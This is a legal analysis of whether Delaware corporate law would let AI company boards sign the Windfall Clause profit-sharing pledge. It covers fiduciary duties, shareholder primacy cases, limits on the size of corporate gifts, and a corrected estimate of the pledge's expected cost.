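# The limits of business judgment deference for binding AI profit-sharing pledges

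## The pledge and the case for its legality

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company developing artificial intelligence promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford University. They envisioned a future in which AI does most of the work people are now paid to do and one or a few firms collect the proceeds. They thought this unlikely but possible, and wanted companies to commit early, while the promise was still cheap to make.

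The proposal raises a legal worry because directors of a for-profit corporation manage other people's money, and they would be committing the company to give away what might one day be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law permits this. They focus on Delaware, where more major American corporations are incorporated than in any other state. No court is known to have ruled on such a pledge, so they infer its legality from decisions on other matters. They disclose that OpenAI helped fund the work and employed O'Keefe, the lead author.

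### Who promises what

The signing company makes its promise to a "distributor", an organization that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues outline a few candidates, including a grant-making fund run by experts and a trust with every living person as a beneficiary. The pledge needs a definite counterparty so that someone can sue if the company doesn't pay. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programs or publicizing the gifts, the pledge is an ordinary contract. If it gives nothing in return, O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on American courts' traditional willingness to enforce promises to charities.

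What the company owes depends on its annual profits before income tax, measured against gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the slice of profits inside its band:

| Slice of annual profits, as a share of GWP | Portion of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
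| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1%. It would owe one hundredth of the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of GWP, and a fifth of the remaining 1%, or 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the company's profits. The overall rate climbs slowly, from a little under 1% of profits for a company at the 1% threshold to about 18% for one at 10% of GWP.

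These profit thresholds are high by historical standards. In 2018 Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company in the world, earned about $111 billion, or 0.13% of GWP, and would have owed roughly $250 million under this schedule. Apple, the second most profitable, would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached the 20% band.

O'Keefe and colleagues chose the 1% rate to match what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is just under the American corporate tax rate of 21%. The low band also has a legal use, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it hard to claim later that it never meant to be bound. They present all the figures as a proof of concept and expect a final version to look different.

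### Directors, shareholders and the lawsuit between them

Shareholders supply a corporation's capital and elect its directors, but under Delaware law the directors run the business. In exchange, the directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's main business court, the Court of Chancery, described these duties as a promise "to be loyal, and to be careful". Loyalty means putting the corporation and its shareholders ahead of oneself, and care means making decisions with reasonable diligence, based on the important information.

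A shareholder who thinks the directors have broken these duties can bring a derivative suit, in which the shareholder pursues a claim that belongs to the company. Someone who objected to a windfall pledge would probably bring this kind of suit against the directors who approved it. The shareholder must first ask the board to take action, or plead specific facts showing that asking would be futile.

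The hurdle is a high one, as Justice Moore (1984), in *Aronson v. Lewis*, made clear for the Delaware Supreme Court. The board of a parking company had given Leo Fink, a 75-year-old who owned 47% of the stock, a salary of $150,000 a year, consulting fees for life afterwards and $225,000 in interest-free loans. A shareholder called this a waste of the company's money and argued that Fink controlled the board. The court held that the complaint didn't contain enough specific facts to excuse him from going to the board first, and sent the case back so that he could try again. (The court reworked the test for excusing that step in 2021, but the step itself remains.)

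*Aronson* is also the usual source for the business judgment rule, on which the legal case for the pledge depends. The rule presumes that directors made their decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was in the company's best interests. A challenger must rebut that presumption, either by showing that directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves or by proving bad faith. A challenger can also show that directors stood on both sides of the deal, or expected a personal financial benefit from it, and that no disinterested majority approved it. The rule covers only decisions, so it would not protect a board that never actually considered a pledge.

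If the presumption holds, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise, unless it was a giveaway so lopsided that it counts as waste. This deference lets directors take worthwhile risks. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of returning $100 million. It is a good bet, worth $20 million on average, but it fails four times out of five. Directors who expected a lawsuit after every failure would turn it down. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to its corporate law, says rational shareholders would not want directors to fear second-guessing over risks taken in good faith.

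The Court of Chancery applied the same thinking in 2009, in a suit by Citigroup shareholders over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), the court recognized that holding directors liable for "wrong" decisions would cripple their ability to earn returns by taking business risk. In its opinion, available on the Delaware Courts website, the court dismissed most of the claims because the shareholders had not adequately pleaded that asking the board to bring them would have been futile.

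Any benefits of a windfall pledge begin at signing, but the company owes large payments only if it later succeeds on an unprecedented scale. The pledge would then look like a terrible deal for shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely heavily on one part of the rationale for the business judgment rule, which is that judges should not evaluate business decisions in hindsight.

### Three levels of review

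Delaware courts defer to business judgment by default, but they sometimes apply stricter standards. Laster (2014), then a sitting judge of the Court of Chancery, explains in *The Effect of Stockholder Approval on Enhanced Scrutiny* that courts move among three standards depending on the extent to which the decision-maker was independent, disinterested and sufficiently informed.

The business judgment rule is the most lenient of the three standards of review. Courts apply enhanced scrutiny, the middle standard, where directors face subtler pressures, as when they defend against a takeover or sell control of the company. The directors then have to show that they acted reasonably. Entire fairness, the strictest standard, typically applies when a majority of the board has a conflict of interest, and the defendants have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

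The choice of standard often decides the case, or at least how much litigation the board must go through. In *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013), a dispute over a merger, the plaintiff first had to rebut the business judgment rule. Once the plaintiff proved that no disinterested and independent majority of the board had approved the merger, the burden shifted to the defendants. The defendants won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the deal, but only after a five-day trial, with more than 650 exhibits and deposition testimony from twenty witnesses. A board that keeps the protection of the business judgment rule can often get a suit dismissed on the complaint alone.

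### The argument in five premises

O'Keefe and colleagues do not number their steps, but their argument comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. A Delaware corporation has the power to make donations.
2. Courts defer to directors who decide to donate, provided the gift could plausibly benefit the company.
3. The pledge would benefit the company, by generating goodwill, helping it to recruit and lowering its political risk.
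4. The right measure of the pledge's cost is its expected cost on the day the company signs.
5. On that day the expected cost is small.

They therefore argue that directors could reasonably believe the pledge is in the company's interest, and that the pledge should survive a challenge under the business judgment rule.

Premise 1 is secure. Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets every corporation donate to charity, science, education and "the public welfare", and sets no limit on the amount. Charitable gifts once counted as beyond a board's powers altogether, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122*, a teaching text. But the power to donate is not enough to establish the pledge's legality. Directors can breach their duties in using a power the company undoubtedly has, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

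That is why they need premise 2. They rely on the legal scholar Jill Fisch, who wrote that courts will not strike down a corporate expense merely because its benefit is intangible or uncertain. They also report that no American court had invalidated a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges. This is limited evidence, since they list only six cases, and two of those were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the court to uphold the gift. Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable, which the ordinary business judgment rule does not.

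O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize the business benefits in premise 3 because without them the pledge is just a transfer away from shareholders. On goodwill, they cite studies that find a positive correlation between corporate social responsibility and financial performance. On recruitment, they note that AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and that employees at Google and Microsoft had protested against uses of their work they thought unethical. They also cite Nyborg and Zhang, who found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

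The claim about political risk is that governments would be slower to tax heavily, regulate or expropriate a company that had already promised to share its profits, perhaps especially foreign governments whose citizens stood to gain. A loose precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor declined so as not to draw attention to the size of the profits.

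Most of this evidence concerns companies that spend money on good causes now, so it may not carry over to a windfall pledge, which promises a donation in a future that will probably never come. Employees or voters may well discount that promise for the same reason that shareholders can. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that goodwill depends on people believing the company will really pay, which they call a challenging bar to meet. They also argue that some benefits don't require the pledge ever to be triggered, since people may worry less about AI just from knowing the pledge exists. This seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. The business judgment rule may not require measurement, because directors only have to hold the belief honestly and on an informed basis.

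Premises 4 and 5 are the most distinctive part of the argument because they make a potentially gigantic donation count as a modest one. O'Keefe and colleagues support them with an expected-cost calculation and an analogy to executive stock options. Premise 5 holds only for a limited time, since the expected cost of signing rises with a company's chance of windfall profits. They therefore call the project time-sensitive, and even suggest that a firm's willingness to sign should count as mild evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

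In their executive summary, O'Keefe and colleagues claim to demonstrate that the pledge is legal, but in their legal section they concede that courts might depart from precedent, and that this is more likely than usual because the contract is so novel. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the shorter conference version, had already called the pledge "somewhat unprecedented" among corporate donations because it would demand so much if triggered. The conclusion therefore holds if courts extend existing law to the pledge in the way O'Keefe and colleagues expect.

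Different objections dispute different premises. Critics who cite *Dodge v. Ford* and *eBay v. Newmark* to argue that a for-profit company exists for its shareholders are disputing premise 2. Miller (2023) states the underlying principle that Delaware defers to directors on how to create shareholder value but does not let them choose a different end. The same critics can also dispute premise 3 if the business benefits look like a cover for generosity. Objections to the size of the gift concern premises 4 and 5. Conflicts of interest on the board also threaten premise 2 because they can lead a court to apply a stricter standard of review, as can a sale of the company under the *Revlon* decision. A shareholder who waits to sue until the payments fall due is disputing premise 4.

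## Whether a for-profit company may give up profit for the public

Critics of the pledge usually begin with *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of Ford Motor's stock, sued because the company had stopped paying special dividends, which had totaled $41 million between 1911 and 1915. In the year to July 1916, the company earned about $60 million, and it ended the year with nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock and dominated the board, meant to pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year and reinvest the rest.

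Henry Ford planned to roughly double the factory, build a smelter on the River Rouge so the company could make its own iron, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The company could have sold every car it made at the old price, so the cut alone gave up at least $48 million a year. He said his ambition was to employ still more men and "to spread the benefits of this industrial system". His testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public, and that shareholders should be content with whatever he chose to give them.

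Ford may also have had commercial motives. The Dodges had started making their own cars, partly with their Ford dividends. Roe (2021) points out that Ford Motor had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for the River Rouge factory. But Ford talked mostly about workers and customers, and the court believed him.

The court ordered Ford Motor to pay a dividend of $19,275,385.96. It calculated that the company could have paid for the whole expansion at once, about $24 million, and still had nearly $30 million left, and concluded that the company had no good reason to withhold the money. But the court let the expansion proceed, reversing the trial judge's bans on the smelter and on any further growth in the company's fixed assets. It remarked that judges "are not business experts".

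In the opinion, the court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end. This is the classic statement of shareholder primacy, the view that directors of a for-profit corporation must ultimately serve its shareholders' financial interest. The court accepted incidental generosity, such as a hospital for employees, but distinguished it from "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others", which is uncomfortably close to how a supporter might describe the Windfall Clause.

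I would not put too much weight on that phrase, though.

Michigan rulings don't bind Delaware courts, and the Dodges were demanding an unpaid dividend from a company with a controlling shareholder, which differs from challenging a gift. Other courts have been more forgiving. In 1968 an Illinois appeals court heard a complaint that the president of the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights for night games because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood. The court dismissed the case and offered its own business reason for the refusal, that a declining neighborhood might reduce the value of the team's ballpark.

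### Craigslist and the poison pill

Delaware's best-known case on the question is *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010), a dispute among the shareholders of craigslist, the classified-ads website. Craigslist gave away most of its service, charging only for job ads in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. It had about 34 employees and three shareholders: founder Craig Newmark, chief executive James Buckmaster, and eBay, which had bought 28.4% of the company in 2004.

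In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its agreement with the other two allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster, who together held a majority of the shares and controlled the board, spent six months consulting lawyers and then took three measures against eBay. One was a poison pill, a device that threatens to dilute any shareholder who crosses a set ownership limit. The court applied a different standard of review to each measure:

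| Measure | Effect on eBay | Standard of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | It could not buy more shares or easily sell its stake as one block | Enhanced scrutiny | Struck down |
| Staggered board elections | It could no longer elect a director on its own | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
| New shares for holders who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over their stock | Its stake fell to 24.9% when it declined | Entire fairness | Struck down |

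The share offer failed because Newmark and Buckmaster stood on both sides of it and got the better deal. Their shares already carried a similar restriction, while eBay would have had to give up the right to sell freely. The staggered board survived because keeping a competitor out of board meetings was a rational business purpose, even though the board could have achieved this in other ways.

Critics of corporate generosity quote the part of the opinion about the poison pill. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler found that they had instead acted to punish eBay, and that they had made no serious attempt to prove that the culture made craigslist more profitable. He also held that a policy of openly declining to maximize a for-profit company's economic value could not legally justify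 the pill. He admired their wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

The ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a donation. The two men had to justify the pill under enhanced scrutiny, whereas a board that makes an ordinary donation starts with the presumption in its favor. Chandler wrote that a court applying the business judgment rule will not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts or higher wages ultimately promote stockholder value. That remark isn't binding, because no donation was at issue, but it is close to what a pledging company would want a Delaware judge to say. eBay also didn't ask the court to make craigslist charge for more of its ads, so craigslist could keep giving away its main service even though it lost on the pill.

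The word "ultimately" limits Chandler's deference. He defers to directors' judgment about how a gift helps shareholders, so they must have made such a judgment.

### The reason on the record

Imagine two AI companies that sign identical pledges. According to the first company's minutes, its directors heard how much the company spends on recruiting researchers and how likely governments are to tax or seize an AI windfall. They discussed an estimate of the pledge's cost and concluded that the company would be better off signing. The second company's directors wrote in their minutes that the gains from AI belong to humanity and that they were signing for humanity's benefit, whatever the effect on shareholders.

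The first board has given a court enough reason to defer, even if the directors were too optimistic about recruitment. The second board has given a plaintiff grounds to sue, because the Delaware Supreme Court, in its 2006 decision on Disney's severance payment to its former president, treated intentionally acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests as a form of bad faith. The second board could therefore lose the business judgment presumption and face entire fairness review, which a gift would be unlikely to pass.

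Good minutes won't protect a board that doesn't believe the reasons recorded in them. After watching Newmark and Buckmaster testify, Chandler concluded that they had "cloaked" a punitive decision in the language of culture. AI executives have said much more in public about benefiting humanity than Ford did, and a shareholder's lawyer would use their interviews as evidence. But a board doesn't seem to lose deference just because its motives are mixed. The Michigan Supreme Court had "no doubt" that philanthropic sentiments had influenced Ford's policy, and it still let him build the factory because the expansion might also turn out to be good business. A board can probably be glad that its pledge would help the world, provided it also honestly thinks the pledge will help the company.

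### Shareholders who own the whole market

Another argument connects the pledge to shareholders' interests through their other investments. Most large investors own shares in nearly every public company. If one AI company captured an enormous share of the world's income, their other holdings might suffer, so perhaps they would be better off if it shared the proceeds and kept the wider economy healthy.

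James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors on a version of this argument. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Alexander, 2022) describes the theory that the directors had breached their duties by ignoring how Meta's operations affected its shareholders' other investments. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled the votes, had about $67.6 billion in Meta stock, so he gained when Meta profited at the rest of the economy's expense.

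In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the suit. He held that Delaware directors owe their duties to their company's shareholders as investors in that particular company, and that this principle is so basic that earlier courts had seen no need to state it. No appeal is known to have changed the result, and *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025) cites the decision without mentioning an appeal.

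McRitchie wanted to force directors to consider the wider economy, whereas a pledging board would only be asking for permission to do so. But the reasoning in the case also weakens the board's position, because if directors serve shareholders only as investors in this company, the board can't count gains to their other investments as a benefit of the pledge.

The economics are also less favorable to diversified investors than they first look. Suppose an investor owns 1% of the AI company and 1% of every other company, and the AI company gives away $100 billion. The gift costs the investor $1 billion. The investor breaks even only if the gift makes the other companies $100 billion more valuable in total. That could happen, but most of the value of a successful donation should go to its recipients, many of whom own no shares.

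### How far shareholder primacy is law

Legal scholars disagree about whether directors must always have shareholders' financial interest in mind. Stephen Bainbridge defends shareholder primacy in *The Profit Motive* (2023), both as a statement of current law and as good policy. Lipton cites him among the scholars who worry that chief executives would otherwise spend other people's money on their own idea of the social good, without the expertise or democratic legitimacy to do so. She also reports that Delaware's judges have become blunter about shareholder primacy in recent years, and quotes one ruling that calls stockholders the only group whose interests are "an end, rather than an instrument" of the corporation.

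Einer Elhauge took the other side in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), arguing that managers have always had some legal discretion to give up profit for the public good. Courts can't reliably tell a decision that sacrifices profit from one that pays off slowly, so any rule lenient enough to protect ordinary business decisions will also protect some that sacrifice profit. Elhauge thought this discretion was desirable within limits. Individual owners feel social and moral pressure to behave decently, but dispersed shareholders mostly don't, so managers with no discretion would run companies more ruthlessly than individual owners would.

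Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between what the law requires of directors and what courts enforce. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes how directors should act, from the standard of review that a court applies afterwards. Bainbridge's view of the standard of conduct is well supported, at least in Delaware. In both *eBay* and *McRitchie*, which were decided after Elhauge's article, the court said that directors must seek value for stockholders. But Elhauge is largely right about what happens in practice, since a court applying the business judgment rule will accept almost any honest business rationale.

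The dispute hardly matters for the company with the careful minutes, but it matters a great deal for the company that cited only the benefit to humanity. That company's board needs Elhauge's view of the law to hold even when directors admit that they are sacrificing profit.

That board can find some support in the work of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law carry weight in court but aren't binding. Its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994) said in section 2.01 that a corporation may devote a reasonable amount of resources to public welfare and philanthropy even if this doesn't increase its profits. In 2022 the institute's members approved a new section 2.01 for its *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance*. It says a corporation's objective is to enhance its economic value for the benefit of its shareholders, but it still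 allows reasonable philanthropic spending that doesn't enhance that value.

The exception in section 2.01 is the best authority for an openly altruistic pledge, but relying on it in Delaware would be risky because the courts there have not adopted it in those terms. Discussing the leading Delaware case on corporate gifts, Laster described the gift as valid because the directors rationally believed it would promote the firm's value. Section 2.01 also covers only a "reasonable" amount, so the size of the pledge is a separate issue.

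### Changing the terms

Most of this trouble comes from the standard terms on which investors buy shares, and a company can change those terms. In *McRitchie*, Laster explained that the charter, the founding document that binds every shareholder, can narrow the company's purpose, limit the powers of the company and its directors, or redirect the directors' duties. He drafted sample clauses for a company that wanted to serve diversified investors, and an AI company could adapt them to commit itself to sharing profits above a certain level. He was tentative about their effect, writing that one "would seem to" shift the directors' duties, and no court appears to have tested a clause written for a windfall pledge. But a shareholder who bought stock under such a charter would find it hard to claim that the pledge was unexpected.

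Investors can also consent directly. Chandler observed in *eBay* that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, "there would be no one to object". A startup with a dozen investors could ask all of them to sign the pledge. A public company with millions of shareholders can't do that, but it could amend its charter, which ordinarily takes a proposal from the board and a majority vote of the shares. Both steps are easiest when the company is young.

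Public benefit corporation status goes further because it changes the directors' duties by statute. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. To sue over the balancing, shareholders generally need to own at least 2% of the stock or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. If the charter names the benefit of humanity, the board could openly cite it as a reason for a decision, but it would still have to weigh the cost to shareholders, so the form doesn't permit a company to give everything away.

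Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are conventional corporations, so the shareholder primacy objection applies more strongly to them. A company can also give up benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped the status by May 2024, according to CNBC. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can normally approve a switch into or out of the status.

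An English board would be wise to have a business reason for this kind of promise, even though English law is sometimes described as friendlier to it than Delaware law. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to have regard to employees, the community, the environment and the long-term consequences of their decisions, where Delaware merely allows them to. But they must do so while promoting the company's success "for the benefit of its members", meaning its shareholders, unless the company has adopted other purposes. The chemical company Brunner Mond had a business reason in 1921, when a shareholder challenged its plan to give £100,000 to universities and other scientific institutions. The court allowed the gift because the company needed trained scientists, which is much like the recruitment argument for the pledge. English law would help Google DeepMind even less, since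 Alphabet ultimately owns the London company and is the shareholder whose benefit counts.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement than any pledge, and it relied on investors' consent. In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a limited partnership to raise money. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors in its documents that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

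Capping investors' returns is legally quite different from a board deciding to give profits away. The investors never had a claim to anything above the cap, so the nonprofit wasn't taking anything from them. The partnership form also helped, because Delaware lets a partnership agreement remove fiduciary duties altogether, which a corporation's charter can't do.

As OpenAI needed more capital, it moved towards terms investors were used to. In its October 2025 reorganization, it replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

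The nonprofit would have received everything above the cap under the old terms. It now receives roughly a quarter of the gains, plus any proceeds from the warrant and less any dilution from new shares. It receives this money as a shareholder, so nobody can challenge it as a gift. If OpenAI also signed a windfall pledge, however, the payments would come partly out of the returns of investors who hold uncapped stock. Its directors would have to justify that under their duty to balance, unless those investors agreed.

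## How large a pledge can be before it is unreasonable or wasteful

Even a board with an honest business reason for its pledge has to defend the amount, because Delaware courts require a gift to be reasonable. This poses a problem for the Windfall Clause, which costs one company $488 billion a year in its designers' own example. Ofer's *Granting Favors*, a study of corporate philanthropy, reports that all American corporations together gave about $29 billion in 2022.

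### A boys' camp and an art museum

The reasonableness test comes from the Court of Chancery's 1969 decision in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*. Girard Henderson controlled Alexander Dawson, Inc., and his ex-wife owned a large block of its stock through Theodora Holding. In 1967, Henderson asked the board to give company stock worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation for a camp for underprivileged boys. The gift was about 2.8% of the company's income that year, which was roughly $19.1 million according to Quimbee's case summary. Theodora Holding sued over the gift and several other transactions.

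The court upheld the gift. It read Delaware's statute as permitting any reasonable donation and called the federal tax rules on corporate giving a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable. Companies could then deduct gifts of up to 5% of their income, and this gift was well within that limit. The court also noted that each dollar given cost the shareholders only fifteen cents after tax (Pearce, 2015, *The Rights of Shareholders in Authorizing Corporate Philanthropy*). Windfall donations would cost shareholders much more per dollar. At today's 21% corporate tax rate, each dollar given costs them 79 cents if it is deductible and the full dollar if it is not.

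The second case involved a much larger gift. Occidental Petroleum's board agreed to build a museum for the art collection of Armand Hammer, its chairman and chief executive. The company would spend about $50 million on construction and $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years, and would charge the museum no rent for thirty years. The Los Angeles Times' *$86 Million for Chairman's Collection* reported that several shareholders sued, calling the gift a waste of corporate assets. Two of them settled, and others went to court to stop the settlement.

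Occidental earned $574 million before tax in 1988, according to the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991). The construction and the annuity came to about 15% of that amount, or 17% with the extra $10 million that the settlement allowed for building costs. These percentages are rough estimates that the court did not state. They include the cost of a parking garage for Occidental's own use and omit the value of the free rent, so the true share could be lower or higher. A figure of 7% also circulates, but it does not appear in the opinion.

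If 15% is about right, the gift was larger than the tax ceiling, which had risen to 10% by then. But the trial judge in *Kahn* decided only whether the settlement was fair, which meant predicting how the shareholders' claims would have fared, so the case doesn't establish that Delaware allows gifts of 15% of income. He thought it "reasonably probable" that the waste claim would fail. He was visibly unhappy about this, and wrote that he might have voted against the museum if he had been on the committee that approved it. The Supreme Court then reviewed his decision only for abuse of discretion.

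The Supreme Court expressly agreed that reasonableness is the right test, so the test is secure. There is less authority for how it applies to a gift of that size, because that application is only a forecast that an appeals court declined to overturn.

### The 10% guide

Companies can still deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. Ofer concludes that shareholders are unlikely to win a challenge to gifts within that limit, even though it can amount to hundreds of millions of dollars for a large public company. Most companies give far less, since large American firms commonly give 1% to 2% of their pre-tax profits.

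In 2025 Congress added a floor to the deduction for corporate charitable giving. For tax years beginning after 2025, a company can deduct only the part of its giving that falls between 1% and 10% of its taxable income, as The Tax Adviser's *Deducting corporate charitable contributions* explains. Quesenberry (2025) warns that a company that doesn't plan around the floor could permanently lose a deduction worth 1% of its taxable income every year.

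The change probably makes little difference to the reasonableness test, because the upper limit is the part courts have used. But it shows that tax rules are only a loose guide to what is reasonable. A gift of half a percent of income now earns no deduction by itself, even though nobody would call it excessive.

Payments under the Windfall Clause exceed 10% of a company's profits once those profits pass about 1.9% of GWP. The company owes 18% of its profits when they reach 10% of GWP, and 34% when they reach 20%. At 34%, it could deduct only about 9% of its profits that year. The tax code lets companies carry the excess forward for five years, but that doesn't help a company that exceeds the deduction limit every year. If a court measured the pledge by these payments, the larger ones would far exceed anything a Delaware court is known to have approved.

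### Why a gift is more exposed than a bad bargain

Shareholders who challenge a donation usually call it corporate waste, which means a transfer of company assets for so little in return that no reasonable businessperson would agree to it. *Lewis v. Vogelstein* (1997) concerned stock options for Mattel's directors. In that case, Chancellor William Allen explained that a deal is not waste if the company received any substantial consideration and the board judged in good faith that the deal was worthwhile, even if it later looks far too risky.

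Suppose a company pays $50 million for a patent that turns out to be worth $5 million. Its directors are probably safe, because the company got something and judges are reluctant to second-guess the price. The directors would be in a worse position if the company handed over $50 million and got nothing, since an outright gift is close to the textbook example of waste.

Taken literally, a requirement of fair exchange would outlaw corporate charity. Delaware law instead asks whether a gift was reasonable, and *Kahn* endorsed this test for claims that a donation was waste. The donor does not have to show a fair exchange, but a court can review the amount, which hardly matters in an ordinary bargain.

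Plaintiffs are still unlikely to win. The shareholders who settled with Occidental had hired William Prickett, the lawyer who won *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving a merger without informing themselves. Even he thought it would be extremely difficult to prove that a charitable contribution was waste.

A board can make a pledge easier to defend by getting something in return. Occidental got its name on the building, the rights of a corporate sponsor and seats on the museum's board. Supporters of the settlement valued the name alone at $10 million. The trial judge viewed that number with "a good deal of skepticism", but he accepted that the company would gain goodwill and could use the museum to promote its business.

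The distributor of windfall money could likewise promise to train AI researchers or run programs in countries where the company wants to operate. These promises would need to have real value, because a court might not regard a few press releases as substantial consideration for hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What the pledge costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues would object that figures in the hundreds of billions measure the pledge's cost at the wrong date, since they measure it at signing. To support this, they cite *In re Tyson Foods* (2007), a Court of Chancery decision about stock options that Tyson, the meat company, granted to its executives.

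*Tyson* is a good authority for judging directors by what they knew when they acted, but in that case their alleged knowledge counted against them. The shareholders alleged that directors had granted options shortly before announcing good news, knowing that the share price would rise. Chancellor Chandler, who later decided *eBay*, let that claim go forward.

An AI company's directors would face the same inquiry. They couldn't defend a pledge by putting the chance of a windfall at 1% if the figure in their internal forecasts was 20%, or if they had just raised money by telling investors that enormous profits were likely.

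The expected-cost calculation, which dates from 2019, works like this:

1. In 2060 the company earns $5 trillion from AI, in 2010 dollars, when GWP is $268 trillion. Its profits are about 1.9% of GWP, so it owes $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of its profits.
2. It owes the same amount every year forever. Discounted to 2019 at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms, the payments are worth $64.9 billion.
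3. The company has a 1% chance of earning such profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an optimistic assumption. The expected cost is therefore $649 million.

They compare this with the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave in cash in 2015, when it was the largest corporate donor. The pledge costs about 60% more, which they present as modest.

The second step mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas discounting at 10% normally means dividing by 1.1. This small annual difference becomes large over 41 years. With standard discounting, the payments are worth about $108 billion and the expected cost is about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donation.

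This error doesn't invalidate the argument. In one respect, the comparison makes the pledge look too large, because it sets the entire cost of a permanent commitment against a single year of Gilead's giving. Spread evenly over all future years, $1.08 billion is only about $100 million a year, which a large technology company could easily defend.

### The pledge as a share of the company

The more serious problem is that a low probability can make the pledge's expected dollar cost small only by making the expected windfall small too. If the company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, the pledge takes 9.8% of the expected value of those earnings to shareholders, and it would take the same share if the chance were 10% or 0.1%.

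O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule makes it easy to calculate the pledge's cost as a share of the company's value, though they do not do so themselves. That share equals the portion of windfall profits that the company would donate, multiplied by the fraction of its present value that comes from the chance of a windfall. The table ignores taxes and any business benefits of signing.

| Profits if the windfall comes | Portion donated | Cost if a tenth of the company's value rests on the windfall | Cost if half does | Cost if four fifths does |
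|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.9% of GWP | 9.8% | 1.0% of the company's value | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 10% of GWP | 18% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| 20% of GWP | 34% | 3.4% | 17.0% | 27.2% |

For a diversified company in 2019, the costs in the left-hand column were probably about right or even too high. Alphabet made its money from advertising, and few investors bought its shares for a remote chance at a percent or two of the world economy.

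The right-hand columns are more relevant to a company that does little except develop advanced AI. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Nobody can tell from these valuations how much investors are paying for the chance of a windfall, but a fairly small chance could account for most of either valuation.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a little over a 4% chance of earning $2.2 trillion a year, about 1.9% of today's gross world product, starting in ten years. At a 10% discount rate, that chance is worth about $400 billion, or four fifths of the company's value. A pledge would cost shareholders about $39 billion on the day of signing, so the board would be wrong to call it low-cost because the odds were 24 to 1 against a windfall.

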